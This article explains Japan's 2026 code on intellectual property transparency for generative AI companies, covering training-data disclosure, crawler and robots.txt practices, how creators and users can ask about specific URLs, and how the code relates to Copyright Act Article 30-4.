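| An operator builds a RAG database so that answers will reproduce parts of articles | Not covered | There is an enjoyment purpose, but Article 47-5 may allow minor, incidental extracts |
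| A developer copies, without paying, a creative database sold for data analysis | Not covered | The copy replaces a sale, so the proviso applies |
| A developer gets around a crawler block on a site whose owner appears to plan a paid dataset | Disputed | The proviso may protect the dataset, but not the individual works in it |
| A developer knowingly collects general training data from a pirate site | Disputed | Knowledge alone does not clearly remove the exception; one opinion is that it makes the proviso more likely to apply |

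## What does the code ask companies to publish?

Several distinctions in Article 30-4 depend on facts that a developer knows and a creator does not, such as whether a crawler got around a block or collected from a pirate site. Principle 1 of the code asks companies to publish an outline that touches on some of these facts. Principles 2 and 3 deal with questions about particular web addresses.

### Companies that serve the public

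The code applies to generative AI businesses, which are either developers or providers. A developer builds a generative AI system and makes it available to the public. A provider puts such a system into an app, a product or a business process and offers the resulting service to the public. A developer's purpose and legal form don't matter, so a hobbyist who releases an image generator for free counts as a developer. An earlier draft had an exception for open-source software, but the secretariat deleted it after companies and copyright owners questioned it, according to the Cabinet Office minutes of 18 August 2026.

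The Cabinet Office's Japanese draft of 18 August defines the public as either people in general or a large number of specified people. A service with ten thousand registered subscribers therefore serves the public, even though the company knows who they are. The provisional English translation, "unspecified individuals or specific groups", is less clear and could suggest that any small team counts.

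The code covers foreign companies that provide systems or services to Japan, and a system or service counts if Japanese citizens can use it. In *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, seminar slides on the August draft, the practising lawyer Watanabe (2026) reads this as covering services with no Japanese-language version and companies with no Japanese subsidiary. Watanabe also points out that the government cannot make a foreign company accept the code.

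### Who is outside the code

The code does not cover people who only do research and development and offer nothing to the public. In principle, it also excludes contractors that handle only part of a developer's work, such as collecting data or training the model. The company that copied a creator's pictures may therefore not have to publish anything. The developer that hired it is still covered, and its outline should include data from third parties.

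The code also excludes systems that use one client's own data and serve only that client or a limited group it chooses. In the code's example, Corporation A offers a general-purpose system to the public, so the code covers A. Corporation B licenses the system from A and adapts it to Corporation C's internal work, using data about C that C supplied. The code does not cover B if the adapted system generates content only from C's data. It also does not cover C, even if C offers the system to its own customers as a chatbot.

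Okada, the lawyer on the government's expert panel, pointed out in August that this example does not limit how many customers C may have. As worded, it could leave a bank with millions of customers outside the code. Okada asked what "a limited circle" meant, and the secretariat's reply did not settle the question.

The condition that the system must generate content only from C's data is also hard to apply. Watanabe warns that a general-purpose model may contribute to the answers even in an ordinary RAG system built on C's documents. Hardly any adapted chatbot would meet a literal reading of the condition, because the model learned to write from A's training data. The code's example suggests a looser reading, since B's system is built on A's and still qualifies. Perhaps only the substance of the answers must come from C.

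Systems for a whole industry usually fall within the code. In another example, Corporation E licenses a general-purpose system from Corporation D, adapts it for industry X and supplies it to Corporations F, G and H. The code covers E only for what E added, on the assumption that D will deal with the general-purpose system. If D has not accepted the code, E may describe a small collection of industry documents while nobody describes the much larger collection used to train the original model.

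The code has two exceptions for industry systems. One covers a system that a company builds using only data from Corporations I, J, K and L, all in the same industry, and provides only to them. As in C's case, the system must generate content only from their data. The other covers systems that are very unlikely to produce infringing content. Nearly all their output must be material in which nobody can directly perceive the creative expression of existing works, or information such as statistics and predictions that helps people make decisions. Watanabe suggests credit scoring and demand forecasting as likely examples.

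Ueno, who also sits on the panel, asked why a general service that reliably prevents infringing output should not also qualify for the exception. The secretariat limited the exception to industry systems because it was thinking of "physical AI", such as software that controls robots, which it expected companies to develop industry by industry. It also feared that a wider exception would invite abuse. The limit makes sense for creators, because a chatbot with an excellent output filter may still have learned from their work, and without the limit its developer would not have to publish anything about that.

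### The model and its training data

Principle 1 asks each company to publish its outline on a public website. The secretariat issued specimen answers to show how much detail it expects. The Cabinet Office document that contains them, *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, has almost the same English title as the code. Companies may use the specimens for reference but do not have to copy them.

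Under the outline, a company first gives its model's name and version, release history, architecture and design, terms of use, and training method. The sample answer for architecture is "Transformer architecture", the design behind most current language models. The sample answer on training is longer but would be true of most chatbots. It describes a model that learns to predict the next word from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and that the developer then adjusts to human preferences.

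Companies had worried that they would have to disclose much more. In its *意見書* (opinion) on the first draft, the Japan Internet Providers Association (2026) objected that architecture and design specifications are technical intellectual property. An answer as general as the specimen would reveal little that competitors did not already know.

The next part concerns training data. The outline should cover:

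- the types of data, including data for RAG
- private datasets, including those from third parties
- public datasets
- data from other sources
- synthetic data, which is artificially generated, and the reason for using it

The specimen's entire answer on web crawling is "Conducted". It lists the types of data as text, images, audio and video. The company in the specimen obtained its private datasets through a licence agreement, used one named public dataset, bought or otherwise received data from one named provider, and used synthetic data to improve security. The specimen does not give the size of any source or name any website.

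The name of a public dataset is probably the most useful of these answers, because creators can look for their own work in the dataset if anyone can download or search it. The mention of RAG also matters, because a company that builds a service on someone else's model often chooses the documents the service looks up. Watanabe argues that the company cannot pass responsibility for those documents to the model's developer.

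A creator cannot learn from an outline which works a company used. Suppose a manga artist suspects that an image generator was trained on her online portfolio. From an outline like the specimen, she would learn that the developer collected images and crawled the web, but not whether it visited her site, which pages it copied or whether any of her drawings ended up in the training data. Watanabe confirms that companies do not have to list all their training data. Some copyright owners asked during the public consultation for companies to disclose individual items, but the government did not adopt the idea.

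### Crawlers and accountability

The company should publish each crawler's purpose, name or identifier, and collection period. The outline should also name any crawlers that belong to other companies. A sample entry gives a crawler's name and the date from which it has collected data continuously.

A crawler normally identifies itself when it requests a page, and many websites log these requests. An artist who runs her own site can search the log for the crawler's published name, see which pages it requested, and block it in robots.txt. An artist who posts on a social media platform usually cannot see the platform's logs. A logged request also does not prove that the page was used for training, since the developer may have discarded it first.

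The outline's section on accountability covers how far the company can trace decisions about the system, who is responsible for it, how the parties divide responsibility and what records they keep. The code asks for this only as far as it is technically possible and reasonable. The specimen names a chief AI officer as the person in charge. For documentation, it only refers to the company's own regulations, so a reader would need to see those to learn what records the company keeps.

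### Nine measures to protect intellectual property

The second half of Principle 1 lists nine measures and asks each company to publish how far it has put them into practice. The secretariat's examples again suggest short answers.

| Measure | Specimen answer |
|---|---|
| Adopt an intellectual property policy, make clear who is responsible, review it at least once a year and publish a summary | The company has a policy and a department that reviews compliance every year |
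| Avoid infringing intellectual property when using data, including for training | The company has a process for this and a clause in its terms of use |
| Use crawlers that obey paywalls and robots.txt, publish the practice for each crawler and announce changes | The company obeys both and publishes its policy |
| Keep training logs for a certain period | The company keeps logs "for the duration of use" |
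| Try to avoid crawling pirate sites | The company reviews information from public bodies, takes steps such as excluding sites, and exchanges information with copyright owners' organisations |
| Take technical steps against infringing output as far as possible | The company uses an output filter |
| Mark the origin of content as far as possible | The company uses digital watermarks and C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from |
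| Tell users not to use output that they believe infringes | The terms of use contain a clause on infringement |
| Give copyright owners a contact point, make clear what they must submit and keep records of responses | The company has a copyright contact point and keeps its correspondence |

In the Japanese draft, the third measure is about crawlers that respect other people's paywalls, though the provisional English version could give the impression that AI companies should put up their own. According to Watanabe, the code mentions both paywalls and robots.txt because a paywall technically prevents access, while robots.txt is only a request that a crawler can ignore. Watanabe advises companies whose crawlers ignore robots.txt to consider whether they need to publish an explanation.

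In the specimen answer about pirate sites, the company relies heavily on public bodies or copyright owners to identify the sites it acts on. The answer does not cover pirated copies that the company may have collected earlier.

The measure on logs could matter more to a creator than anything in the outline, because a company that has deleted its records may be unable to check whether it used a particular site. A footnote in the code quotes government guidelines that advise companies to consider how important logs are for establishing liability for damages when deciding how long to keep them. But the code sets no minimum period, and the specimen's phrase "for the duration of use" does not make clear whether the logs should outlast the model.

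### How a company complies or explains

A company that accepts the code publishes a statement of acceptance on its website. It also publishes there what it does under each principle and, if it does not follow one, why. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) therefore describes companies as accepting "all or part" of the code.

Next, the company notifies the Cabinet Office's secretariat by email. The Cabinet Office's notification form is less than a page long and has fields for the names of the company and its representative, a contact person and the address of the web page with the disclosures. According to Akinai, a company that has difficulty publishing on its own site can send its document to the Cabinet Office, which will put it online.

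Before adding a company to its public list, the secretariat checks only that the company is in business and that the page exists. Being listed therefore doesn't certify good conduct, and a company that declines most of the code can appear beside one that follows all of it. Once listed, a company should review its disclosures every year "as a general rule" and announce any changes.

Under the code, a company may decline a principle because, for example, it does not fit technical reality, but the company should try to make its reasons understandable to users and copyright owners. A company that cites a clause in its terms of use limiting disclosure must also explain why it wrote the clause. This applies even to a company that has said it follows the principle, if its terms largely negate the principle in practice.

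Cost is a harder reason to justify. A panel member speaking for start-ups asked in August whether a small company could decline to answer disclosure requests because it lacked the money. The secretariat replied that cost alone would be hard to accept as an explanation, but a company that gives this reason will still appear on the list.

Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan's AI code puts 'explain' to the test*, finds that the final text gives more substance to what it means to explain. That is true of the rule on terms of use, but for Principle 1 the secretariat supplied only one sample explanation. In it, a company declines to name the business that licensed a model to it, citing a confidentiality agreement and saying the matter is central to its business. Okumura, the Keio University professor on the panel, asked for more examples, and the secretariat promised to work on an FAQ.

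Watanabe expects large companies to consult the list when they choose AI suppliers and to ask about gaps in a supplier's disclosures. Yosuke Okada, a panel member from the AI industry (not the lawyer of the same surname), evidently saw this possibility too. He asked the government to make sure the code did not become an excessive burden in public tenders or stock exchange listings.

Comparing companies' disclosures may be difficult, however. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the public consultation, some respondents wanted a standard, machine-readable format. The code instead states the hope that disclosures will become standardised as companies publish more of them.

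### What a company may withhold

The code does not require companies to disclose sensitive information, which it defines as trade secrets and information about safety or security. The secretariat added this statement to the introduction and to all three principles in August 2026, after the public consultation. The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry association, welcomed the change in its 20 August comments on the revised draft.

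A company that withholds an item from its outline should still give its reason. Yosuke Okada asked whether a company could refuse to disclose something because it would lose a technical advantage over competitors. The secretariat answered that this sounded close to a trade secret, and that companies should judge for themselves.

The code does not define a trade secret, which gives companies wide discretion over what to withhold. Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects only useful information that is not publicly known and that its holder manages as a secret. By that standard, a company would struggle to justify withholding the name of a crawler that identifies itself to every site it visits. It would have a better case for withholding a list of its licensed datasets, which could show competitors how it built its model. The code gives creators no way to test a company's reason for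 withholding information.

The code also asks everyone to refrain from "immediately criticizing" a company solely because it has not disclosed some of the items. The secretariat added this request in August too, and presented it as a way to encourage orderly dialogue. The request fits awkwardly with comply or explain, which depends on public judgement. But it is worded narrowly, and does not discourage anyone from criticising a company for giving a poor reason, making a false statement or withholding nearly everything.

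## How can a creator or user ask about a particular web page?

A manga artist who reads a company's outline may learn that the company crawls the web, but not whether it collected anything from her portfolio. Principles 2 and 3 of the code set out how people can ask the company about this. Principle 2 is for people in legal proceedings or preparing them, and Principle 3 is for people who have generated something with the company's system. A company can accept the code and still decline either principle, so the artist can check its published statement before asking. Akinai reports that Google and the Japanese AI company ABEJA, for instance, have said they will not answer copyright owners' questions about individual addresses.

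### Creators with a legal claim in view

Principle 2 covers requests from a person who is bringing or preparing a lawsuit, mediation or other legal procedure to protect their rights or "legally protected interests" in creative content. This includes content such as text, images, music, film, games and programs. The person's lawyer, or any other agent legally allowed to act in court, may also ask. "Legally protected interests" is broader than copyright and would probably include those of a voice actor who objects to an imitation of their voice.

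The claim can be against someone other than the AI company. For example, an artist preparing to sue a T-shirt seller who used an image generator might want to ask the generator's operator about her website. According to the Cabinet Office minutes of 18 August 2026, the secretariat had such cases in mind as well as claims against the AI company. If the claim is against the AI company, the code lets the company decide how to respond in light of its litigation strategy.

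Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the government's panel, doubted that companies would answer voluntarily once a dispute had started or was about to. The secretariat replied that AI companies in some foreign lawsuits had disclosed information without a court procedure forcing them to, and said it hoped for similar cooperation in Japan. Okada's doubt seems justified where the artist plans to sue the company, but she has a better chance of an answer when her claim is against someone else.

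A request under Principle 2 has to meet three conditions:

- The requester gives reasons for the company to believe that she is in legal proceedings or preparing them.
- She states what she will use the answer for, and pledges not to use it for anything else.
- She identifies the web address and explains what about it led her to ask.

The first condition in the Japanese draft of 18 August requires the requester to supply the reasons. The Cabinet Office's provisional English version garbles this condition and appears to require the AI company to supply them. The code does not list acceptable documents, but a lawyer's letter describing the planned claim would presumably be enough. An artist who has not yet decided whether to see a lawyer may not qualify, even though the company's answer could help her decide.

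### An artist asks about website A

In the code's example of a typical request, an artist finds AI output that is identical or similar to work she posted on website A. She sends the company the address of the page that shows the work and asks whether the company's crawlers covered that domain, meaning the site as a whole, and whether the domain was a source of training data that the company received from someone else. The Japanese draft makes clear that she provides the address, although the provisional English suggests that she asks the company for it.

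A creator or user has to know which service produced the output before asking about a web page. In the typical case, they already know. If they don't, a watermark or a C2PA record might identify the service, but only if the company added one and nobody has removed it.

The creator submits the address of one page, but the answer is typically about the whole domain, so how much she learns from a "yes" depends on the site. If the site is her own portfolio, she learns that the company or its supplier was collecting from a site that contains little except her work. If it is a platform with millions of users, she learns almost nothing about her own drawing. In either case, the crawler may have missed her page, or the company may have discarded it before training.

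A creator or user could try asking about the exact page under Principle 2, whose general wording covers whether the data used for training or validation contains a given address. The code calls for companies to answer in as much detail as possible. The data covered includes crawled pages, private and public datasets, and synthetic data. Principle 1 expressly mentions material used for RAG, but Principle 2 does not, so if a publisher asks which articles a chatbot looks up, the company may answer that the question falls outside Principle 2.

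The address or other information must also be something the company can "easily access and verify", which is ambiguous. The phrase most naturally describes what the requester supplies, so it would exclude a page the company cannot open, such as one behind a login. But a company might read it as a limit on how hard it must search its own records. A company with disorganised records could then refuse a request without having to show that an answer was impossible.

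### The address and not the work

A footnote in the Japanese draft narrows the question further, saying that Principle 2 is not meant for asking whether the work itself was among the material crawled. Okumura, the Keio University professor, told the panel that this was hard to follow. Okumura took it to mean that a requester may ask whether the data includes a certain web address, but not whether it includes something that resembles the requester's own work. The secretariat confirmed this reading.

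Okumura suggested adding words to contrast the two questions, and the secretariat apparently did so. The provisional English translation of the final code excludes questions about the work that go "beyond the scope of" the address or other information supplied. The rest of the English footnote is misleading because it has "typical terms of service examples" where the Japanese draft refers to the typical case in the code's detailed rules. Readers might think that each company's terms of use set the limit.

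The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), a Japanese anti-piracy body, had instead asked companies to treat the address as a way to identify a work, not as the location of a training source. It wanted them to check in good faith whether their data included the work, for instance in a video, and not merely whether they had collected from the address. CODA argued that even when AI output closely resembles an existing work, the owner finds it extremely difficult to prove that the developer used the work. CODA's paper is listed in the minutes of the panel's 21 April meeting, the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026).

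The difference matters because people copy pictures from one site to another. Suppose a fan reposts the artist's drawing on a message board, and a crawler collects it there without visiting website A. If the artist asks about website A, the company can truthfully answer "no", although it trained its model on her drawing. Under CODA's version, the company would have had to look for the drawing rather than the website.

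The artist can also ask about the message board, since the conditions do not restrict her to her own site, but she has to know that the copy is there. A novelist who publishes only in print might similarly have to find a pirate site that carries the book. The code allows requests about "URLs or other information" but does not explain what the other information could be.

CODA's version would have answered the question creators actually have, but the government's version is much easier for companies to carry out. A company can look up a domain in its crawling records, whereas finding every copy of a drawing would mean comparing it with an enormous number of images and deciding which are similar enough to report.

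### Users who notice a resemblance

Under Principle 3, anyone who has generated content with a company's system may ask about it, even if they are not involved in a legal dispute. Typically, a user generates an image with service A and notices an identical or similar image on website B. Before putting the image in an advertisement, a designer in this position might want to know whether the model could have learned from website B.

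The designer sends the company the generated image, the prompt that produced it and the address on website B. The image and prompt show that the designer used the service. The designer also has to state the purpose of the request and explain why the address is relevant. In the typical case the user describes how they intend to use the image, but the formal condition concerns how they will use the answer, so it would be sensible to state both.

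The designer can then ask whether website B's domain was within the scope of the crawling or was a source of data from a third party. A footnote like the one in Principle 2 also applies, so the designer cannot ask the company to search its data for similar images from other sites.

Having to supply the prompt may deter some users. If the designer typed an illustrator's name or asked for a copy of a particular picture, the disclosure request gives the company a record of it. Under the General Understanding, a user's deliberate attempt to obtain a copy can matter when a court decides who is responsible for infringing output.

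### The pledge not to use an answer in litigation

Anyone who asks under Principle 2 or Principle 3 must pledge to use the answer only for the purpose they state. A user who asks under Principle 3 must also pledge not to use it for litigation, mediation or other dispute resolution. Principle 2 does not require this second pledge, so a creator who states that she wants the answer for a lawsuit may use it for that lawsuit, but not for a press campaign or an unrelated claim.

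The litigation pledge in the Japanese draft refers to *filing* a lawsuit or *applying* for mediation or another procedure, while the provisional English version of the final code covers use in the proceedings generally. Suppose the owner of website B sues the designer, who wants to use the company's answer in their defence. Under the Japanese wording, the designer could argue that defending a case is different from filing one, at least if the original request gave self-defence as a purpose. The English wording makes that argument harder. Principle 2 might not help either, because it is for people seeking to protect their own rights or interests in content.

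An artist could also use Principle 3 by prompting a service until it produces something like her own drawing. She would not need to be preparing a claim, but she could not use the answer to start one. If she might want to sue, Principle 2 is the safer choice. The code does not prevent her from making a request under Principle 2 later, but she would have to meet its conditions.

In August, Okumura asked why the draft let companies consider their litigation strategy under Principle 2 but not under Principle 3. Okumura suggested that this was because Principle 3 concerns users' own output and these users promise not to litigate, and the secretariat agreed. The provisional English version of the final code still includes the note about litigation strategy under both principles. The note makes little sense under Principle 3, since someone who has promised not to use the answer in a lawsuit is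 less of a threat to the company.

### Fees, repeated requests and timing

Companies may take steps against abusive requests, such as charging a fee or limiting the number of requests within a given period. The code sets no maximum fee or minimum number of requests they must allow, but it tells companies to avoid measures that would discourage people from asking, make asking difficult or cause them to give up.

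A limit on the number of requests that seems reasonable for an illustrator with one portfolio site could be a serious obstacle for a manga publisher, which might need to ask about dozens of domains to cover hundreds of titles. The code does not state whether a company should count a request that lists several addresses as one request or several.

There is no deadline for an answer, but companies should try to respond promptly and within a reasonable period. Under Principle 2, they should also avoid delays that would make it harder for the requester to enforce her rights. The artist would do well to mention when she intends to file her lawsuit, so that the company can take that date into account.

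The code encourages each company to publish a policy on how it handles requests. The company may consider technical difficulties, cost, the purpose of the request and the kind of legal proceedings involved. The Japanese draft adds that such a policy is meant to spare companies an excessive burden. The main benefit for requesters would be finding out the fee, the limits and the required documents before applying.

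### When the provider does not know

Many providers build their service on another company's model and may have no records of how that company trained it. If a provider cannot answer for this reason, the requester may ask it to name the model's developer. In the Japanese draft, this rule applies when the provider receives the request, but the provisional English translation wrongly applies it when the requester is an AI business.

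The artist then has to make a new request to the developer, which may have declined Principle 2 or never accepted the code. A provider might also refuse to name the developer because of a confidentiality agreement, which is the reason used in the secretariat's sample explanation for Principle 1. The artist would then have no answer and no one else to ask.

### Which refusals count as an explanation

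A company that does not answer should explain why, but some reasons are not enough on their own.

| Company's reason | Does it count as an explanation? |
|---|---|
| An answer is technically impossible | Yes, if the company gives the necessary grounds |
| The company has no system for answering yet | Only if it also explains when the system will be ready, in view of the size of its business |
| The answer would reveal a trade secret or sensitive safety or security information | It can, but the company should first consider the request sincerely and be willing to discuss it |
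| The terms of use exclude such requests | Only if the company also explains why it wrote that clause |
| Answering would cost too much | Hardly, if cost is the only reason |

The code gives no example of technical impossibility, but a plausible one is a developer having trained its model on a public dataset that no longer included the source addresses. A company that deleted its own training logs might also be unable to answer, but that explanation would suggest it may not have followed the measure in Principle 1 on keeping those logs for a certain period.

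Yosuke Okada, the panel member from the AI industry, asked whether a company could cite a trade secret as grounds for claiming technical impossibility. The secretariat said no, because the two are separate reasons for not answering. A company that can answer but wants to protect a secret should rely on the code's statement that it does not force anyone to disclose sensitive information. The distinction should stop companies from presenting a commercial choice as a technical limit, but it does not make refusal much harder, since a company can give the other reason.

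The last row of the table comes from the secretariat's 18 August statement, not the code itself. The secretariat reasoned that the text on technical impossibility mentions no other ground, and that businesses already have to pay to meet other social norms and should plan to cover this expense from their earnings too.

The secretariat gave small companies some flexibility. If the necessary technology were so expensive that only a few businesses could obtain it, a company might argue that it had no real access to it. The secretariat treated lack of access as a separate matter from cost. It left each company to judge initially whether its circumstances qualified.

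## Does the code change what Article 30-4 allows?

No, training that Article 30-4 permits stays lawful whether or not the company accepts the code, follows it or publishes anything. Only parliament can narrow an exception in the Copyright Act, and the Cabinet Office's final text states that the code is not legally binding.

Failing to publish an outline does not infringe copyright, and Article 30-4 does not require disclosure, so a developer that discloses nothing can still rely on the exception. A developer that copies a paid analysis database without paying still infringes copyright, even if it discloses the copying on its website.

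### The code's silence about the exception

The provisional English version of the final code does not mention Article 30-4 or the Copyright Act, though it names other laws, including the AI Promotion Act and the Civil Procedure Code. The Japanese draft of 18 August did not mention the Article 30-4 exception either.

Both sides had asked the government to say more about Article 30-4. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote on 20 August that the code should expressly state what the article permits. It also asked for confirmation that the Agency for Cultural Affairs had not changed its interpretation. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes of 21 April, the anti-piracy body CODA complained that foreign companies were reading the article too broadly, and asked the government to remind them that training with an accompanying enjoyment purpose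 is itself unlawful.

The final text contains neither statement, so neither side can cite the code to support its reading of the exception. Article 30-4 applies in full whether or not a guideline repeats it, but someone who reads only the code cannot tell which of its expectations are already law. This may matter for foreign companies. The newspaper association told the April hearing that some had never heard of the General Understanding and that others were unsure whether Japanese law applied to them.

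### What the law requires and what the code adds

| Measure in Principle 1 | What Japanese law already requires | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Not infringing others' rights | Companies must not infringe, but copying within Article 30-4 is not infringement | Publishing what the company does about it |
| Paywalls | Article 30-4 has no rule on paywalls, but contracts and laws on access controls may apply | Using crawlers that respect them |
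| robots.txt | No general duty to obey; ignoring it may matter under the proviso if the site's owner sells or plans a dataset | Obeying it, publishing the practice for each crawler and announcing changes |
| Pirate sites | No clear ban on collecting training data there, but knowingly doing so increases the risk of liability for output | Trying to avoid crawling them |
| Training logs | Article 30-4 requires none | Keeping them for a certain period |
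| Output filters | No duty to install one, but the company may be liable for infringing output | Taking technical steps as far as possible |

The law on paywalls is stricter than Article 30-4 alone. The Copyright Act treats breaking certain technical access controls as infringement, except where doing so causes the owner no unreasonable harm. Logging in with someone else's password can also violate a separate law on unauthorised computer access.

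Read literally, Principle 1 only requires a company to disclose its "status of response" to each measure, so a company that truthfully publishes that it ignores robots.txt complies. But the government worded the measures as things companies should do, so it evidently hopes companies will carry them out too. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026), ABEJA, speaking for eleven AI start-ups, complained at a hearing on 23 April 2026 that under the draft, companies were expected both to carry out the measures and to publish the details.

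#### Not infringing others' rights

The clause on infringement expressly includes AI development and training. BSA warned that readers might conclude lawful training infringes copyright. It asked the government to amend or delete the clause, or at least remove the reference to development and training, but the government kept the clause.

Read literally, the clause does not narrow Article 30-4. Removing the reference to training could also have misled readers, by suggesting that training never infringes copyright. Some training does, such as fine-tuning a model to reproduce a manga artist's characters.

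The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which said it had considered the views of both AI and content businesses, made a more practical objection at the 21 April hearing. Because infringement is hard to judge, it wanted the code to ask only for feasible precautions and to give companies some credit for explaining why their use falls within Article 30-4. The final text doesn't mention such credit, but a company can publish that explanation in its outline.

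#### Pirate sites

In its January 2026 submission, BSA supported voluntary efforts to avoid pirate sites, especially those confirmed to supply unauthorised copies repeatedly and for profit. It asked that any expectation be workable and not lead to censorship of online information.

Commercial broadcasters said at the 23 April hearing that people upload large amounts of infringing material to major platforms and social media as well as to pirate sites, and they wanted developers to exclude all of it from training. The final clause covers only "so-called pirate sites", which would not naturally include a mainstream video platform where users post recorded television programmes. A company could therefore follow the clause and still train on many unlawful copies. Article 30-4 would probably allow that copying, since it does not require a lawful source.

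#### Training logs

The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted the code to specify how and how often companies should record training data, and how long they should keep the records. The Japan Association of New Economy asked for a limit based on what is economically reasonable. It was concerned about short-lived services, such as an advertising campaign that turns users' photographs into AI images, where keeping data after the campaign creates its own risks.

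The phrase "a certain period" leaves companies the discretion the business federation wanted, but the clause may still require new work. ABEJA's representative told the April hearing that a typical crawler starts from a site's home page and follows links, and does not automatically record every address it downloads from.

#### Output filters

Companies already have a legal reason to filter output, since effective safeguards can reduce their liability for that output. If a court also treated the safeguards as evidence that a company had no enjoyment purpose, following this clause would help the company defend its training under Article 30-4.

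Much depends on whether the filter works. CODA told the 21 April hearing that earlier image and video generators it tested produced nothing when given the prompt "Doraemon", the name of a famous manga character, but freely produced the character when the prompt was worded differently. Broadcasters wanted companies to publish the specific steps they take to prevent infringement. The Japan Association of New Economy replied that no company can prevent every infringement, and that detailed descriptions would help people get around the safeguards.

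### Is the robots.txt clause an informal opt-out?

Article 30-4 has no opt-out, but if every company followed the code's clause on robots.txt, website owners could keep their sites out of future training by editing that file.

Before the government drafted the code, the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) promoted robots.txt as an easy and clear way for owners to refuse unauthorised training, with little burden on developers. In April 2026 the broadcasters asked for a more explicit rule requiring companies to get permission before using any site whose owner objects, whether for training or for RAG.

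The Japan Association of New Economy argues that robots.txt is a tool for managing server load, not for protecting copyright. It also fears that strict compliance with robots.txt could obstruct services that people want, such as household-budget apps that collect a customer's account data with consent. The association is right about the tool's origins, but website owners can also use it to protect copyright. Its argument about the tool's purpose is more convincing when a site blocks all crawlers, since the owner may only want to protect a slow server. A line that blocks a named AI training crawler leaves much less doubt about the owner's wishes.

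The clause provides no remedy. Suppose an illustrator blocks Company A's crawler from her portfolio site and the crawler copies her drawings anyway. If Company A is training a general model and does not aim to reproduce her work, Article 30-4 still permits the copying. She can publicly accuse the company of breaking its own policy, but that does not give her a copyright claim. Company A could also announce later that it will no longer obey robots.txt.

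Blocking crawlers also has practical limits. The newspaper association told the 21 April hearing that its members had found crawlers that ignored their blocks, operators that did not disclose their crawlers' names, and companies that obtained the data through other businesses. Tamura, a member of the government's expert panel, pointed out that some crawlers collect pages for both search engines and AI training under a single setting. A newspaper that blocks such a crawler also disappears from the search results.

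Tamura also thought the draft might demand too much of companies, because its reference to machine-readable instructions "such as" robots.txt might require them to obey any format someone invents. Tamura suggested limiting the clause to standardised formats, but the final wording is still open-ended. BSA raised a related concern, since technology companies and creative industries are already negotiating international standards for expressing objections to AI training.

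The clause gives a newspaper with its own website a way to opt out, but only with companies that choose to follow the clause. It helps an illustrator who posts on social media much less, because only the platform can edit the site's robots.txt file.

### Could a crawler policy become evidence under the proviso?

The newspaper association told the panel that services that bypass robots.txt may infringe copyright. The General Understanding supports this only where the copying damages the market for a dataset that the site's owner sells or plans to sell.

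A published crawler policy could help such an owner prove part of the case. Suppose a publisher licenses a carefully selected archive for data analysis and blocks Company A's training crawler. The publisher's server records thousands of requests for blocked pages under that crawler's name, although Company A states on its website that the crawler obeys robots.txt. Company A would have to explain whether the crawler malfunctioned, someone ignored the policy, or another crawler used its name. If Company A had instead stated that the crawler ignores robots.txt, the publisher could more easily show that the company bypassed the block deliberately.

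The publisher would need evidence beyond the policy to prove the rest of its claim, for example that Company A's collection reproduced the creative selection or arrangement of the publisher's database.

Publishing crawler names could also help developers. A publisher that has left a well-known training crawler unblocked will find it harder to show that it had a dataset to protect, or to argue that it did not know which crawler to block. But if a developer honestly states that it ignores robots.txt, that statement may be used against it, while a company that stays outside the code creates no such evidence.

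### The technology associations' case

Technology associations see the code as a way to discourage conduct that parliament chose to allow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned that the draft "risks reopening substantive copyright questions" that Japan had settled. It argued that the government should not use soft law to raise doubts about whether training is legal while leaving the statute unchanged.

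BSA added that Article 30-4 reflects a decision to spare developers the cost of negotiating permissions and the uncertainty about whether they may use data. A company that obeys the law can therefore reasonably expect no further demands, but under the code's comply-or-explain approach, it may have to justify lawful conduct in public.

The associations also doubted that the code would be voluntary in practice. The Japan Association of New Economy noted that Glass Lewis, an American firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had begun mentioning AI governance in its guidelines. Investors might therefore regard a company that does not follow the code as acting in bad faith. The federation also cited a parliamentary resolution accompanying the AI Promotion Act, which warned against excessive burdens and disclosure.

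The government met some of these concerns. In August it added a statement that the code is not legally binding. It also removed a reference to the EU's AI Act, which the December draft had named as a model for its copyright measures. The final text omits a passage in that draft about rewarding companies through government programmes, which BSA had objected to.

The associations' argument about legal certainty is weaker than their argument about commercial pressure. A Japanese court would apply the same test to the copying before and after the code. A company that ignores robots.txt may also cite Article 30-4 as its reason, since the code does not rule that out. However, customers and investors may expect more than legality, and the government has given them a list of what to ask about. Watanabe, the practising lawyer, likewise describes a shift from judging whether conduct is lawful to preparing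 to explain it, in seminar slides for corporate lawyers.

BSA also told the April hearing that developers would move to countries with more predictable rules and train less on Japanese data. It gave no figures, and the code would still cover a company that trained abroad but offered its service in Japan. CCIA objects to the code covering such companies, arguing that copyright law is territorial. But asking a foreign company what data it used is different from applying Japanese copyright law to its copying abroad.

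### Consent, payment and amending Article 30-4

The newspapers' best argument is about bargaining. As the association told the 21 April hearing, AI companies have little reason to sign a licence when they can collect articles without permission. Newspapers also find it hard to negotiate because they do not know what the companies have used. The code may help with this lack of information, but Article 30-4 is a large part of why companies have little reason to sign.

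Two days later, book and magazine publishers accepted that AI, like people, has to learn from earlier works. But they argued that AI has almost none of the limits on time and energy that human readers have, and that it never forgets. If its output replaces the works it learned from, they said, people will lose the means to create new ones. They asked AI developers to train only under licence and to pay for the works they use.

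The broadcasters complained that people read an AI-generated answer and never visit the website that supplied the information. Their members depend mainly on advertising, which also funds disaster reporting and investigations. They argued from the premise that developers should not train on works without permission if people will enjoy the output. The legal test, however, is whether the developer aims at enjoyment of the training works themselves. The broadcasters also lose visitors largely to services that look up and summarise current pages, which the law already limits more tightly than general training.

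These are arguments for a different law, or for companies to do more than the current law requires. In 2023 the newspaper association asked for an amendment to Article 30-4, but none of the newspaper, publishing, broadcasting or music bodies repeated that request in their presentations at the April 2026 hearings. The newspapers wanted the government to consider legislation quickly if companies disregarded the code, and the Recording Industry Association of Japan suggested that some duties might have to become mandatory. Parliament could act on either proposal by requiring disclosure, without changing the exception.

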